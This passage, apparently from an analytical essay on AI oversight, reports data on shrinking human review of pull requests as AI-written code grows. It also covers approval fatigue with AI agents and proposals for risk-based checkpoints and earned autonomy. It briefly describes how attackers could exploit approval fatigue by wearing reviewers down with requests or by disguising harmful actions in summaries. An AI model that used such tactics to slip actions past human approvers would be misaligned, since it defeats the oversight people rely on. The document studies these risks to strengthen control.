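The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the amount of code:

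| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing them (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives rough totals. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 39 received a written comment from a human reviewer and 11 received no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, of which about 65 received a comment and 99 received no human review. People were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number that received no human review had grown about ninefold.

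Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, nor did they follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, and the automated reviewers may have caught much of what people would have caught. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The study by He and colleagues doesn't rule out such problems. It also didn't measure a detection rate, so we can't tell whether effective control fell.

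The company's experience only partly fits the hypothesis. The target and the later choice to send many changes through AI review and automatic approval were both deliberate decisions by one executive. Human review declined as a result, but the company's measure of success didn't include it. If someone had asked managers in June 2025 whether they would accept a third of pull requests going without human review in return for twice the output, they might well have agreed. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

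The case offers some support for the last step in *Gradual Disempowerment*, since the company's main measure of success did not show that people were checking less. But managers could still reverse the loss by requiring human review again and accepting slower work, at least while they employ people skilled enough to do the review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider study covering projects from 224 organisations, also found less human attention to AI developers' code. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests made with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for the others.

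Reviewers may write fewer comments per line simply because changes have become longer, so these figures exaggerate the loss if the extra lines are routine. Some of the changes with no sign of AI use were probably written with AI too. Still, comments per line fell similarly in both groups, which suggests that the growing volume of code may be reducing the attention people give to all of it. Similarly, a study by He and colleagues at their company found that AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review when comparing changes by the same author in the same month.

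### When people can't approve every action

Many organisations have adopted AI before deciding how to supervise it. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners. One, from a national government ministry, said that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies. This is one person's account, but it resembles Odum's marshes more than the software company does, because staff adopted AI before the ministry had settled its rules. Bosch and colleagues propose that organisations give AI only as much authority as they can supervise, but haven't yet tested whether organisations that do so have fewer failures.

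A report on AI agents concludes that people can't approve every step in an agent's long chains of actions, and that the industry's own evidence already shows approval of individual actions under strain. The report accompanies a consensus on AI safety research that followed an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and involved more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Microsoft wants only uncertain or higher-impact actions to go to a person for approval. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity call approval fatigue a central weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing people down with requests, or by making a harmful action look harmless in a summary.

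Most of these statements come from companies that sell agents and benefit when customers accept fewer interruptions. The statements are consistent with the trial in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But they are much better evidence that having people approve every action fails than that any particular replacement works.

The companion report recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky an action is and whether it can be undone. Between those points, people could monitor the agent live or review its actions in batches, with help from other AI systems. Agents that proved reliable would get more freedom. But the main report warns that leading AI companies increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so the people in charge may struggle to check that supervision.

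Letting agents earn freedom is more defensible than granting it by default, because someone has to examine the agent's record first. But the scheme needs a rule for taking freedom back. In the simple model of relaxed and restored permissions, users who never restore any eventually relax them all, and an organisation that rewards good performance with more freedom but never withdraws it would do the same. The record also has to come from comparable work. A year of editing test files without a mistake is little evidence of how an agent would handle customers' bank details.
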